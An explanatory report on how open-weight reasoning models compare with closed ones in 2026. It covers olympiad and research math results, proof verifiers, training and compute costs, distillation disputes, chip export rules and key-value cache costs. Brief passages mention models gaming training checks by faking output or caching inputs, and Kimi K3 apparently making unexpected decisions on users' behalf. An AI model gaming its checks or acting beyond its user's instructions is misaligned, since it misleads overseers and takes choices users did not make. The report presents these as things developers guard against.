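DeepSeek's model solved five of the six 2025 IMO problems, scoring 35 points, the same as Google and OpenAI. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. These results are weaker evidence than an official entry would be, because the problems had been public for months and DeepSeek arranged its own marking. When the model's proof fell short, it could usually identify the real faults. This is useful because a system that can detect its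 own errors can keep searching for a correct proof.

### How much comes from training and how much from thinking

By 2026 a much smaller model could do the same. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (Li, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) describes SU-01, which was built from a reasoning model with 30 billion parameters, of which about 3 billion are active for any one token. The Shanghai AI Laboratory led the project.

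The researchers first trained the smaller model on 338,000 worked examples from a larger DeepSeek model, including examples of checking and repairing proofs. In each pass through the data, they started with the examples that the smaller model predicted least well. In trial runs on different data, a random order had damaged the model's existing skills far more than this order did.

Two rounds of reinforcement learning followed. The first rewarded correct final answers. The second used DeepSeekMath-V2 to judge whole proofs, turned some failed attempts into repair exercises, and replayed the rare successes on hard problems so the model could learn from them again.

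To solve a problem, SU-01 writes a solution, reports the errors in it and revises it. It accepts a solution that passes five checks in a row. A run can last up to 30 rounds, and each problem gets at most ten runs. On one contest, a typical first solution took 106,000 tokens, a revision 83,000 and a check 29,000, so a problem that used every round of all ten runs would take more than 30 million tokens.

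Li and colleagues measured the model after each stage. AnswerBench asks for short final answers to olympiad problems, and ProofBench requires full proofs.

| Stage | AnswerBench | ProofBench, basic | ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 69.2 | 33.8 | 6.2 |
| After worked examples | 59.8 | 57.6 | 14.8 |
| After rewards for right answers | 77.2 | 76.7 | 25.2 |
| After rewards for sound proofs | 77.5 | 77.1 | 38.1 |
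| With the checking loop | – | 91.0 | 49.5 |

On the advanced proofs, training added 32 points and the extra thinking added 11, though the split might be different if the loop had come earlier. The starting model shows that a good AnswerBench score is a poor guide to how well a model writes proofs. Rewards for sound proofs helped almost only on the hardest problems.

The loop made a larger difference in the contests themselves. SU-01 scored 21 points on the 2025 IMO problems without it and 35 with it. On the 2026 USA olympiad, its score rose from 15 to 35, equal to the best of the 340 human contestants. These gains are approximate because an automatic grader gave the lower scores and human experts gave the higher ones. Problems 1 and 3 of the IMO went from one point each to full marks. Problem 6 stayed at zero because the model reduced it to a simpler problem by rearranging columns in an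 invalid way. Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek had all failed this problem too.

SU-01's olympiad skill carried over only partly to science. On research-style problems in physics, chemistry and biology, it scored 11.7%, less than a third of the 36.7% scored by OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5. SU-01's score excludes its checking loop, so the fair comparison is with its score on ProofBench's olympiad proofs before the loop, which was 57.6%, over two-thirds of GPT-5.5's 80.7%.

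### Where extra attempts stopped helping

The best evidence about extra attempts comes from an official entry in the 2026 olympiad. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes the entry, a system built on NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active at a time. The system used the public release of the model and two versions the team had trained. The team trained one on some 415,000 examples of writing, checking and repairing proofs. It trained the other by reinforcement learning on 9,597 problems that the public release solved at least once, but not every time, in four attempts.

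For each problem, the three versions together wrote 384 proofs, using eight prompts that suggested different strategies, such as starting from lemmas or looking for counterexamples. The two specially trained versions then each judged every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if all 16 judgements were favourable. If none was accepted, the system sent up to 16 of the best proofs back with their critiques for 192 revisions, with a maximum of eight rounds. All three versions scored the finalists to decide which proof to submit.

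The olympiad's graders gave the system 30 points, one more than it needed for gold. It solved four of the six problems completely and got a single point for each of the other two, Problems 3 and 6.

The easiest proof took 5.6 million tokens to find. All six submissions were ready within 100 minutes, after 707 million tokens. The system kept searching on the two problems it had failed until the 4.5-hour deadline, but its submissions didn't change. By then the whole run had used 2.31 billion tokens and about 4,800 GPU-hours. The team let it continue past the deadline. After 8 hours and 25 minutes, and another 610 million tokens, it found a better attempt at Problem 6, which independent mathematicians unofficially gave four points out of seven, a gain of three. Problem 3 never improved.

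Moshkov and colleagues also compared ways to use extra tokens on 30 development problems, worth 210 points in total and graded by a jury of three closed models. The version trained by reinforcement learning scored 135 with 128 first-round attempts per problem and 139 with 256. When they instead added 64 attempts by the version trained on examples to the original 128, using about the same number of extra tokens, the score rose to 159.

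Five of the problems had accepted proofs only from that second version, and doubling the first version's attempts solved just one of them. Attempts by one model tend to fail in the same way, so the formula for independent attempts overestimates how much the hundredth attempt helps.

In an audit of 300 proofs, the 16-vote verifier panel accepted only 1.1% of the wrong proofs, but it also rejected 81.3% of the right ones. The team still had good reason to prefer it, because accepting a wrong proof ends the search for that problem, while a rejected proof stays in the pool, where the model can revise it or the system can submit it at the end. Requiring only 14 of the 16 votes would have let through 17% of the wrong proofs.

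Even so, one proof with a fatal error got a perfect mark from every judge, including the public version, which had no vote on the panel. The proof depended on an invalid rearrangement of columns, the same sort of mistake SU-01 had made. More votes from the same models wouldn't have caught the error, but the jury of closed models gave the proof zero. At the olympiad, however, the jury overrated the failed proofs on Problems 3 and 6, as the Nemotron judges did, by about two points in total.

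A better model can also make much of this machinery unnecessary. For *DeepSeek wins IMO Gold on 12 cents*, Cline, which makes a coding assistant, ran eight models on the 2026 problems and had the proofs graded blind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, also scored 30, for 12 cents. The olympiad's graders didn't mark its proofs, so the two scores of 30 aren't quite comparable, but the difference in cost is very large.

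### What closed models do with unsolved problems

The four open systems were tested on problems with known answers. Closed models have since gone well beyond that. In January 2026, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, the mathematician Daniel Litt said that models were then at about the level of a contest problem. In May, during a routine evaluation, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946.

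The conjecture concerns the maximum number of pairs exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Erdős thought this number grew only slightly faster than n, as n^(1 + o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. A square grid achieves this rate, and for decades most mathematicians believed that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's announcement, which tedsanders posted as *An OpenAI model has disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry*, reports that for infinitely many n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero.

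Erdős expected the number of unit-distance neighbours per point to grow more slowly than any positive power of n, but in the new arrangements it grows at least as fast as a fixed positive power. Someone who trusted the conjecture would have spent their attempts trying to prove it, and more attempts would not have helped because the conjecture is false.

In August OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of its Astra model, on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many problems it had tried and failed to solve. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes Noam Brown saying that the company had tried other major problems without success.

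TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI's next release, on 6 October 2026, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups and came after the company gave an internal model about 4,000 problems. If each group stands for one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. The papers cover number theory, algebraic geometry and other fields. Some of them make progress on questions connected with the Riemann Hypothesis and two other Millennium Prize Problems that were still open, though they don't solve all three. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* adds that the release contains Lean versions of many of the proofs, with more to follow, and summaries of the model's reasoning for ten results.

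Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of these results came from a single prompt to a single agent, and that the average result used about as much computation as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. By contrast, the Nemotron system wrote 384 proofs in its first round on a single olympiad problem. This is evidence against the idea that closed models are ahead mainly because their developers can afford more attempts.

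OpenAI spread its effort over thousands of problems rather than thousands of attempts at one. This is a sensible way to look for successes when some problems are much easier for a model than others and nobody can tell in advance which. But the 9% is then an average over problems of very different difficulty, so it is a poor guide to the model's chances on any particular one.

Heavy use of computation has a place in research. OpenAI had earlier solved the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, using far more computation than the average October result required. But it did so with one of the strongest models in existence.

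### When another attempt is worth making

Whether extra attempts help depends first on how likely each one is to succeed. If the chance is one in a million, 5,000 attempts will almost certainly all fail. Better training can raise that chance, and it is the only thing that will help when a problem needs an idea the model never produces. The IOI study gives a small-scale example, in which three of the four models couldn't have reached gold even with a perfect judge choosing from 5,000 programs per subtask.

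Then something has to recognise the solution, which gets harder as solutions get rarer. Suppose that a share q of the proofs are right, and that a verifier passes a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones. The share of passed proofs that are right is

qa / (qa + (1 − q)b)

The Nemotron panel passed 18.7% of correct proofs (a = 0.187) and 1.1% of incorrect ones (b = 0.011). If half of all the proofs are correct, 94% of those that pass will be correct. That figure falls to 15% if one proof in a hundred is correct, and below 2% if one in a thousand is. The audit set had unusually many plausible-looking proofs, so the panel would probably do better on an ordinary pool. Still, a verifier that is good enough for an olympiad can be nearly useless on a research problem, where almost every attempt is wrong.

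Tasks avoid this difficulty when they have a reliable check that takes little compute. Programs with thorough tests are a familiar example. Proofs written in Lean are the best one, because b is practically zero and one correct proof among a million failed attempts is enough. Someone still has to make sure that the formal statement matches the intended claim, and the model has to be able to write proofs in Lean. But the checker works the same way for every model, so it helps an open model as much as a closed one.

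Much valuable work has no such check. Thousands of attempts at a research plan, or at the kind of engineering judgement that Surge AI tests, would produce many plausible drafts and no good way to choose among them. A stronger model might choose well, as the jury of closed models did with the proof that Nemotron wrongly accepted, but anyone with access to that model could have given it the task instead.

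Closed developers can also pay for extra attempts, and they start with better models. An open model with a hundred times the budget may match last year's closed system, but by then closed systems have improved. DeepSeek took four months to match closed models' scores on the 2025 olympiad. A year later, the open entries scored one point above the gold cutoff, while the best closed models, according to Cline, had perfect scores.

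## How are open reasoning models trained, and at what cost?

Getting a better starting model requires training, whereas anyone can pay for more attempts at a problem. The final training run of a leading open-weight model costs millions or tens of millions of dollars. The experiments before it usually cost several times as much, and developers publish much less about them.

### The base model

Most of the recent open-weight leaders are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer holds many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for any one token, according to Moonshot's technical report on the model. The parameters in use are the active ones, and they determine how much arithmetic training takes. A common estimate is

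operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 stands for about two operations per parameter when the model reads a token and four more when training adjusts the parameters.

Denain and Wu (2026) convert operations into dollars in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI. They assume that an H800, a GPU that Nvidia made for the Chinese market, does useful work at 15–35% of its peak speed and rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. The table applies those assumptions to DeepSeek-V3 and to the model sizes and token counts in three technical reports, *Kimi K2* (2025), *GLM-5* (2026) and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

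| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Estimated cost of the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | $4–18 million |
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | $4–17 million |
| GLM-5 | 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | $8–38 million |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | $12–54 million |

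The method can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, which took 2.788 million H800-hours to train. That means the chips ran at about 33% of peak speed, near the top of the assumed range. A less experienced team would use the chips less efficiently and pay more to train the same model.

The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the training text, some of which models now generate. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the report on a family of six fully open models, describes a training mix with about 10 trillion synthetic tokens.

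### What the low DeepSeek figures leave out

DeepSeek-V3 cost $5.6 million to train, at $2 per GPU-hour. According to Guo and colleagues, turning its base model into R1 took another 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000 at the same price. Both figures cover only the final training runs, though people often quote them as the cost of building a frontier model.

Lambert notes in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* (Interconnects) that DeepSeek explicitly excluded its earlier research and its trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data from its reported training cost. In *Moonshot AI's CEO Says Reported USD4.6 Million Cost of Training Kimi K2*, Lv (2025) quotes Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin, as saying that the $4.6 million figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is "not an official number". Yang added that the cost is hard to quantify because research and experiments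 make up a major part of it.

Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai), had to disclose their computing bills when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu compared those bills with the estimated cost of each company's released models, and added their earlier estimate for OpenAI.

| Company | Period | Spending on research compute | Share that went to final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
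| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 – September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu | July 2024 – June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for small-scale trials, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models. MiniMax's share is higher partly because of its video generator, and drops to about 12% without it. If DeepSeek's share was in this range, the compute behind V3 would have cost $25–58 million rather than $5.6 million. That is a crude guess, since the shares cover a year of releases, not a single model.

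DeepSeek had the hardware for it. In early 2025 SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had access to about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, which it shared with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it came from. Running together, that many GPUs would complete 2.788 million GPU-hours in about 56 hours.

Rental prices don't include the cost of researchers either. A team of 150 people at $200,000 each per year would add $30 million a year, more than five times the cost of V3's final run.

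V3 would cost roughly $5.6 million for someone who already had the code, the data and every setting, and who made no mistakes. This matters for the lag because a follower can learn many of the right settings from other people's papers and products. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs. MiniMax fits that prediction and Zhipu doesn't, but Denain and Wu don't put much weight on evidence from three companies.

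### Building tasks that a program can mark

Reinforcement learning in mathematics needs only questions with known answers, but training a model to do software engineering requires a computer with the project installed, a task, and a way to check whether the model has completed it.

Zhipu built more than 10,000 of these environments for GLM-5 from public code in nine programming languages. It collected real bug reports along with the changes that fixed them. A program then installed each project and sorted its tests into two groups. Tests that fail before the fix and pass after it show whether a model has solved the problem, and tests that pass both times show whether it has broken anything else.

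For search tasks, the team wrote questions from a collection of over two million web pages. They discarded questions as too easy if a model with no tools got them right at least once in eight tries, or if an early search agent could answer them in a few steps. They also discarded questions with more than one defensible answer.

Running the tasks is itself a large engineering job. Kimi K3's training and evaluation used 51 million sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) built from 1.5 million disk images, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's close reading of Moonshot's report and code. Moonshot gave each sandbox its own operating-system kernel because aggressive agents had been crashing lighter sandboxes that share a kernel.

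Developers also have to design the checks on the assumption that the model will cheat. Moonshot's tests for GPU code reward speed but penalize programs that gain it by storing earlier inputs or calculating less precisely. A web project that only fakes the finished product scores zero.

For tasks that have no test suite, DeepSeek has the model judge its own answers against written criteria, and trains it to write and judge at the same time. This needs few human labels, but a model that judges its own work can miss the same errors as the writer, as the Nemotron judges did at the olympiad. Zhipu combines fixed rules, which are precise but cover few cases; trained scoring models, which are consistent but easier to fool; and language-model judges, which are harder to fool but noisier.

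Developers can also buy environments. If Lambert is right, followers get them later at a steep discount.

### Long attempts leave chips idle

R1-Zero's attempts were thousands of tokens long. An attempt at an agent task can now be a million tokens long, and some attempts at the same task take far longer than others.

Suppose 16 GPUs each work on one attempt. Fifteen finish in ten minutes and the last takes two hours. If the model can't update until all 16 attempts finish, the GPUs are busy for 270 of the 1,920 GPU-minutes, or 14% of the time. Adding GPUs doesn't shorten the wait, because the update still depends on the slowest attempt.

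The usual remedy is to generate attempts and update the model on separate GPUs. In the Nemotron olympiad project, Moshkov and colleagues used 512 GPUs to write proofs, 64 to judge them and another 512 to update the model. The proof-writing GPUs kept a fixed number of problems in progress instead of waiting for each batch to finish, and the training GPUs updated the model after every 2,048 usable attempts.

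Moonshot instead pauses the unfinished attempts once a set fraction has finished, updates the model, and resumes them in the next round. The sandboxes have to pause too. Saving one takes 133 milliseconds and resuming it takes 49. Pausing is worthwhile because a sandbox can spend about 98% of its time waiting for the model's output. According to codepointer, these savings let an experiment with million-token attempts fit on a few hundred GPUs.

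Zhipu also speeds up the slowest runs themselves. It stores numbers at lower precision during generation and has the model draft several tokens ahead. It processes long inputs on separate machines, because one agent loading a huge file could otherwise stall generation for all the others.

Attempts can be interrupted when machines fail or more urgent jobs take their GPUs. *DeepSeek-V4* points out that restarting interrupted attempts from scratch is mathematically wrong, because it favors short attempts. Suppose an interruption hits 1% of attempts for every thousand tokens they write, and half of all attempts would take 2,000 tokens and half 100,000. About 98% of the short attempts finish without interruption, but only 37% of the long ones do. If every interrupted attempt restarts from scratch, long attempts make up 27% of the training data instead of half, and the model learns to think less.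 DeepSeek therefore saves each token as the model writes it and resumes interrupted attempts from the last saved token.

### The model changes while it is still writing

To keep the chips busy, the trainer may update the model while attempts are still running. One version may then write the beginning of an attempt and a later version the end, but the update rule assumes that the current model wrote all of it. Learning from text that an older version wrote can make the model worse or, in the worst case, cause training to collapse.

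GLM-5's training handles this one token at a time. The system records the probability the model gave each token when it wrote it, and later computes

r = probability under the current model / probability when written

If r is close to 1, the token still represents what the model would do, and the trainer uses it. If r falls outside set limits, the trainer ignores the token. With limits of 0.8 and 1.28, for example, the trainer uses a token whose probability has risen from 20% to 22% (r = 1.1) and ignores one whose probability has dropped from 20% to 2% (r = 0.1). Because the system logs the original probabilities, it doesn't need to keep copies of the model's older versions.

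Moshkov and colleagues discarded attempts that were more than four updates out of date. Zhipu has a similar cut-off, and also drops attempts that failed because the sandbox crashed, since those would penalize the model for errors it didn't cause.

The two sides can disagree even when the weights are identical. For each new token, GLM-5 looks back at only the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens. Some fast routines for selecting them gave slightly different results from run to run, and training with those routines made the model's performance fall drastically after a few steps. A slower routine that always made the same selection fixed the problem. Details like this seldom show in a finished model's answers, and a team that had to discover them itself could lose weeks.

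### One reward for a hundred thousand tokens

The group method used to train R1 gives every token in an attempt the same score. If a model spends 30,000 tokens of a 100,000-token proof on a hopeless idea before succeeding with another, training reinforces the hopeless idea as strongly as the one that worked. If an attempt fails because of a single bad step, training makes all its good steps less likely too. These errors average out over many attempts, because useful steps turn up more often in successes, but long attempts take too much compute to repeat many times.

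Before reinforcement learning starts, Zhipu trains its model on worked examples for agents that include mistakes and the recovery from them. It doesn't update the model on the mistaken passages, so the model learns to recover from mistakes without learning to make them.

A denser signal comes from a method called on-policy distillation. DeepSeek first trains separate specialists for mathematics, coding, agent work and other fields, each by reinforcement learning. A single final model then writes its own attempts, and the relevant specialist in effect grades every token by how likely it would have been to write the same thing. GLM-5 uses the same idea to recover skills that later training stages have eroded, with the score

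log (specialist's probability / model's probability)

If the specialist gives a token a 50% probability and the model gives it 25%, the score is +0.69. If the specialist gives it 5%, the score is −1.61. Because each token has its own score, Zhipu didn't need to compare attempts and could use one per question instead of 32.

DeepSeek-V4 combined more than ten specialists this way, and Kimi K3 combined nine, covering three fields at three levels of effort. For its largest model, the K2-Horizon team used a cheaper method, merging the specialists' weights directly and then repairing the result with further examples. According to DeepSeek's report, merging weights tends to lose performance, but settling that would take a comparison on the same models.

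None of this removes the original difficulty. The specialists still had to learn from final rewards, and on-policy distillation only spreads what they learned.

Training on long, hard tasks can also affect how the finished model behaves. Moonshot warns in its announcement of Kimi K3 that the model may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, and attributes this to the emphasis on such tasks in training.

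### Distillation from somebody else's model

DeepSeek's specialists and its final model belong to the same company. The controversial kind of distillation trains a model on the output of another developer's stronger one. NVIDIA's olympiad project is a well-documented and entirely open example, with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the teacher:

1. **Choose the questions.** The team picked 15,879 proof problems, using earlier pass rates to concentrate on difficult ones.
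2. **Collect the answers.** The teacher wrote several proofs for each, with up to 400,000 tokens per attempt. Problems that remained unsolved went back, with critiques, for up to three more rounds. The team also collected assessments of the proofs, and assessments of those assessments.
3. **Filter.** The team removed anything unfinished or badly formed. It kept every valid assessment that gave a proof full or partial marks but only a sample of the zeros, so that wrong proofs wouldn't dominate. This left 414,890 examples. More than half of them assess a proof, and only 58,543 write one from scratch.
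4. **Fine-tune.** The student learned to predict this text token by token. One pass took about 1,600 steps on 512 GPUs, and the team kept the version from step 1,300 after testing on 133 other problems.

American developers also use Chinese models in this way. According to Fortune (2026), Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its model Inkling.

A student model can learn its teacher's way of working cheaply. It doesn't have to discover the habit of checking a proof through thousands of failures, because the examples already contain it. But this approach has limits. Examples from a DeepSeek model improved the proofs of SU-01, a small olympiad model, but made it worse at short-answer problems until reinforcement learning repaired the damage.

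A student model that learns by copying text also gets little practice at recovering from its own mistakes, because most of that text follows the teacher's reasoning. On-policy distillation would help, but DeepSeek's version needs the teacher's probability for every possible next token. Anyone with the teacher's weights can compute these probabilities, but a customer of a closed model normally gets only text.

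Distillation can't replace the base model either. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. If each was 5,000 tokens long, they would total about 65 billion tokens, or about 0.2% of the tokens used in the first stage of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's training. At $15 per million tokens, Moonshot's price for Kimi K3's output, that much text would cost about $1 million. That is a low price for a set of polished examples, but the model trained on them must already have most of the knowledge.

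### Why closed developers show only a summary

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding o1's chain of thought, and the one about competition has held up best. The chain is the most valuable thing a rival could copy because it shows how to split up a hard problem, when to doubt a result and when to abandon an approach. The answer may be a single number, and a model trained only on answers learns to state them without reasoning through the problem. Training on a short summary is a little better, but the summary leaves out most of the false starts and checks.

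Hiding a closed model's chain of thought makes distillation harder but does not prevent it. Developers can use the closed model's correct answers to grade a student model's answers, so that the student develops its own reasoning through reinforcement learning. Agents also expose much of their work, because they often run commands and edit files on the customer's own machine.

Closed models can also help developers choose which hard problems to train on, without supplying any training text. For GLM-5's reinforcement learning, Zhipu looked for problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could solve.

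### How much of the catching-up is copying?

On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common and not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using it to build competitors.

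*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. One unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

The official's view has some support. Thirteen million exchanges is a serious effort, and Anthropic reported smaller numbers for DeepSeek and Moonshot. The testing company Andon Labs also found that GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Denain and Wu mention this finding but give it little weight, because the web is now full of text written by Claude and a model could pick up the name there.

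However, R1-Zero learned to reason from right and wrong answers alone, with no worked examples from any other model at that stage. No amount of Claude's output would have supplied the sandboxes, the staleness limits or a stable selection routine. Lambert thinks the focus on distillation shows a blind spot about training environments. Cloutier and colleagues describe followers identifying the leader's key advance, rebuilding it and using distillation to speed up the process.

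This evidence suggests that the shortcut is one factor among several, rather than the main reason, that open models are so close to closed ones. But the lag is only a few months on most measures, so a shortcut that saves even two months would account for a good part of that closeness. Both the accusation and the defence are compatible with this. A better test would be to measure how the lag changes if American companies manage to stop the practice.

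### Chips

US export controls have kept the most advanced AI processors from Chinese developers, at least officially. "We knew we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute," Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said in early 2026, according to Fortune. Nvidia made the H800 in response to the controls. It calculates as fast as the company's H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, a disadvantage when thousands of chips train one model together.

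Chinese developers responded by getting more out of each chip. Moonshot estimates that Kimi K3 turns compute into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2. With a million tokens of text in memory, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token and 10% of the working memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. These large gains make long reasoning much cheaper. But they don't close the gap by themselves, because the methods are public and a closed developer with more chips can use them too.

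Many Chinese labs also got round the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China, so they never had to import them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Unnamed sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

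Slower releases would widen the lag even if each new model were as good as before. Suppose an open model arrives two months behind the closed ones. If its successor comes six months later, the lag grows from two months to eight before it drops again, and averages five. If the successor comes a year later, the lag grows to fourteen months and averages eight. Other open developers would release some models in the meantime, but the rule applies to all the Chinese ones.

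Chinese chips are the obvious substitute. Zhipu has adapted GLM-5 to seven domestic chip platforms, including Huawei's Ascend. Its account mostly covers running the model efficiently, so it is stronger evidence that these chips can run GLM-5 than that they could train the next model.

### What would widen or narrow the lag

A chip shortage would probably reduce experiments before it affected final training runs, because experiments and other research use most of the compute and are the easiest to postpone. A developer that copies well can manage with fewer experiments for a while. It will have more trouble if the leaders also stop revealing what works, and the summaries, account bans and secrecy about training methods already limit what they reveal.

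Open models could also fall further behind closed ones as training shifts to specialized office work. Programming tasks are cheap to build because public code contains many bugs with known fixes, but accounting and legal work have no public equivalent.

Better models also make their successors easier to build. Late in Kimi K3's development, an early version of the model did most of the team's work optimizing GPU code. Open developers can benefit from this, but closed developers have stronger models for the same work, often months before anyone outside the company can use them.

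Publishing training materials lowers the cost for later teams, which can follow a tested method and pay for only the final training run, without repeating the expensive experiments that led to it. The K2-Horizon team released its data and intermediate models along with the finished ones, and NVIDIA released the examples, code and trained models from its olympiad project.

The chip rule alone could slow open models only so much, because it doesn't apply to American developers. Amazon's Ergo is already close behind Kimi K3.1 Pro. If Moonshot and DeepSeek stalled, American open models could take the lead within months, provided their developers kept publishing. But those developers would also be worse off without the Chinese models, since both Thinking Machines and NVIDIA's olympiad team trained on text generated by those models.

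## What does it cost to run a model that reasons for hours?

Training a model is a one-time cost, but running it costs money every time. An hour of continuous reasoning by the best open-weight model costs $2 or $3 through Moonshot's paid service. Renting enough GPUs to run a private copy costs about $87 an hour, even when the copy is idle.

### Why long chains are expensive

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the GPUs fetch the active weights from memory and do a fairly small amount of arithmetic with them. They also need information about the earlier tokens. Each layer of the model computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. The layer compares the key with later tokens to measure how relevant this token is to them, and the value holds the information it passes on. Recomputing the keys and values at every step would waste a lot of arithmetic,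 so the server keeps them in memory. This record, called the key-value cache, grows with every token the model reads or writes.

GPUs usually take longer to read a model's data from memory than to do the arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter model, on a rack of 72 Nvidia GPUs. The weights take up 500 GB and the rack can read 576 TB a second, so reading all of them takes about 0.9 milliseconds. The GPUs can then apply the weights to hundreds of users' tokens at once, so those users can split the cost of reading them. But each user's cache is different, so the GPUs have to read it for that user alone.

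Long texts therefore make sharing less useful. In Epoch AI's basic model, a rack's total output stops rising at about 870 users if each has 8,000 tokens of text, and at about 130 if each has 25,000, partly because longer texts require extra arithmetic. Epoch AI also estimated that all the Blackwell GPUs of this type that Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025 could together generate 20 billion tokens a second for users with 8,000 tokens of text each. For users with 128,000 tokens each, 16 times as much text, the total would fall by a factor of 40, to 500 million tokens a second.

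### How big the cache gets

For most models, the size of the cache in bytes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number × tokens

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A head is one of several lookups that a layer runs in parallel. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) applies the formula to Llama-3-70B, an older open-weight model from Meta with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. The cache takes 327,680 bytes per token, or 328 GB for a million tokens, which is more than four H100 GPUs can hold.

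DeepSeek-V3 needs much less, although it is a far larger model. In each layer it compresses the keys and values of all its heads into one list of 576 numbers, so the cache takes

61 layers × 576 numbers × 2 bytes = 70,272 bytes per token

*Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives the same figure. At that rate, a million tokens would take about 70 GB. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), storing a separate key and value for every head would take 57 times as much, or about 4 TB.

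Even 70 GB is a lot for one user. A server with eight of Nvidia's B300 GPUs has 2,304 GB of memory. DeepSeek-V3's weights fill about 671 GB of that at one byte each, leaving room for some 2,300 conversations of 10,000 tokens or 23 chains of a million. (V3 can't actually take in a million tokens, but newer models can.)

The GPUs also have to reread the cache for each new token. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so when a chain runs alone, the GPUs read more cache than weights at each step once the chain passes about 530,000 tokens. The total cache read over a chain grows with the square of its length, so a chain ten times as long requires a hundred times as much cache reading.

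### Storing less of the past

Zhao and colleagues review the main ways to shrink the cache. Attention heads can share keys and values, as they do in Llama. The server can store each number in fewer bits, usually with little loss of quality. Using one byte per number instead of two would cut V3's cache to 35 GB per million tokens. A model can also keep only the most recent part of the text, but Zhao and colleagues warn that this weakens reasoning over long texts. It seems a poor choice for a proof that depends on a lemma from 100,000 tokens earlier.

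GLM-5 looks back at only the most relevant earlier tokens, which reduces how much data it reads. This doesn't by itself reduce how much it has to store, since any earlier token might become relevant later.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another design, Kimi Delta Attention, which stops most of the cache from growing. A layer of this kind keeps a table of fixed size. When a new token arrives, the layer looks up the table's current value for the token's key, compares it with the new value, and writes the difference into the table. Older information fades at a separate rate for each row. A fixed table can't preserve everything in a long text, so the model uses this design in three out of every four layers and ordinary attention in the fourth. Its memory use still grows, but only about a quarter as fast as it would if every layer had an ordinary cache. Moonshot's Kimi K3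 also uses this kind of attention, according to the cloud company DigitalOcean.

DeepSeek's tenfold reduction with V4-Pro would cut V3's 70 GB to 7 GB, so a server can hold many more long chains than in 2024. But users now also run far longer chains.

### From hours to dollars

At 50 tokens a second, a model writes 180,000 tokens in an hour. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* measured Moonshot's current model at 77 tokens a second, or about 278,000 an hour.

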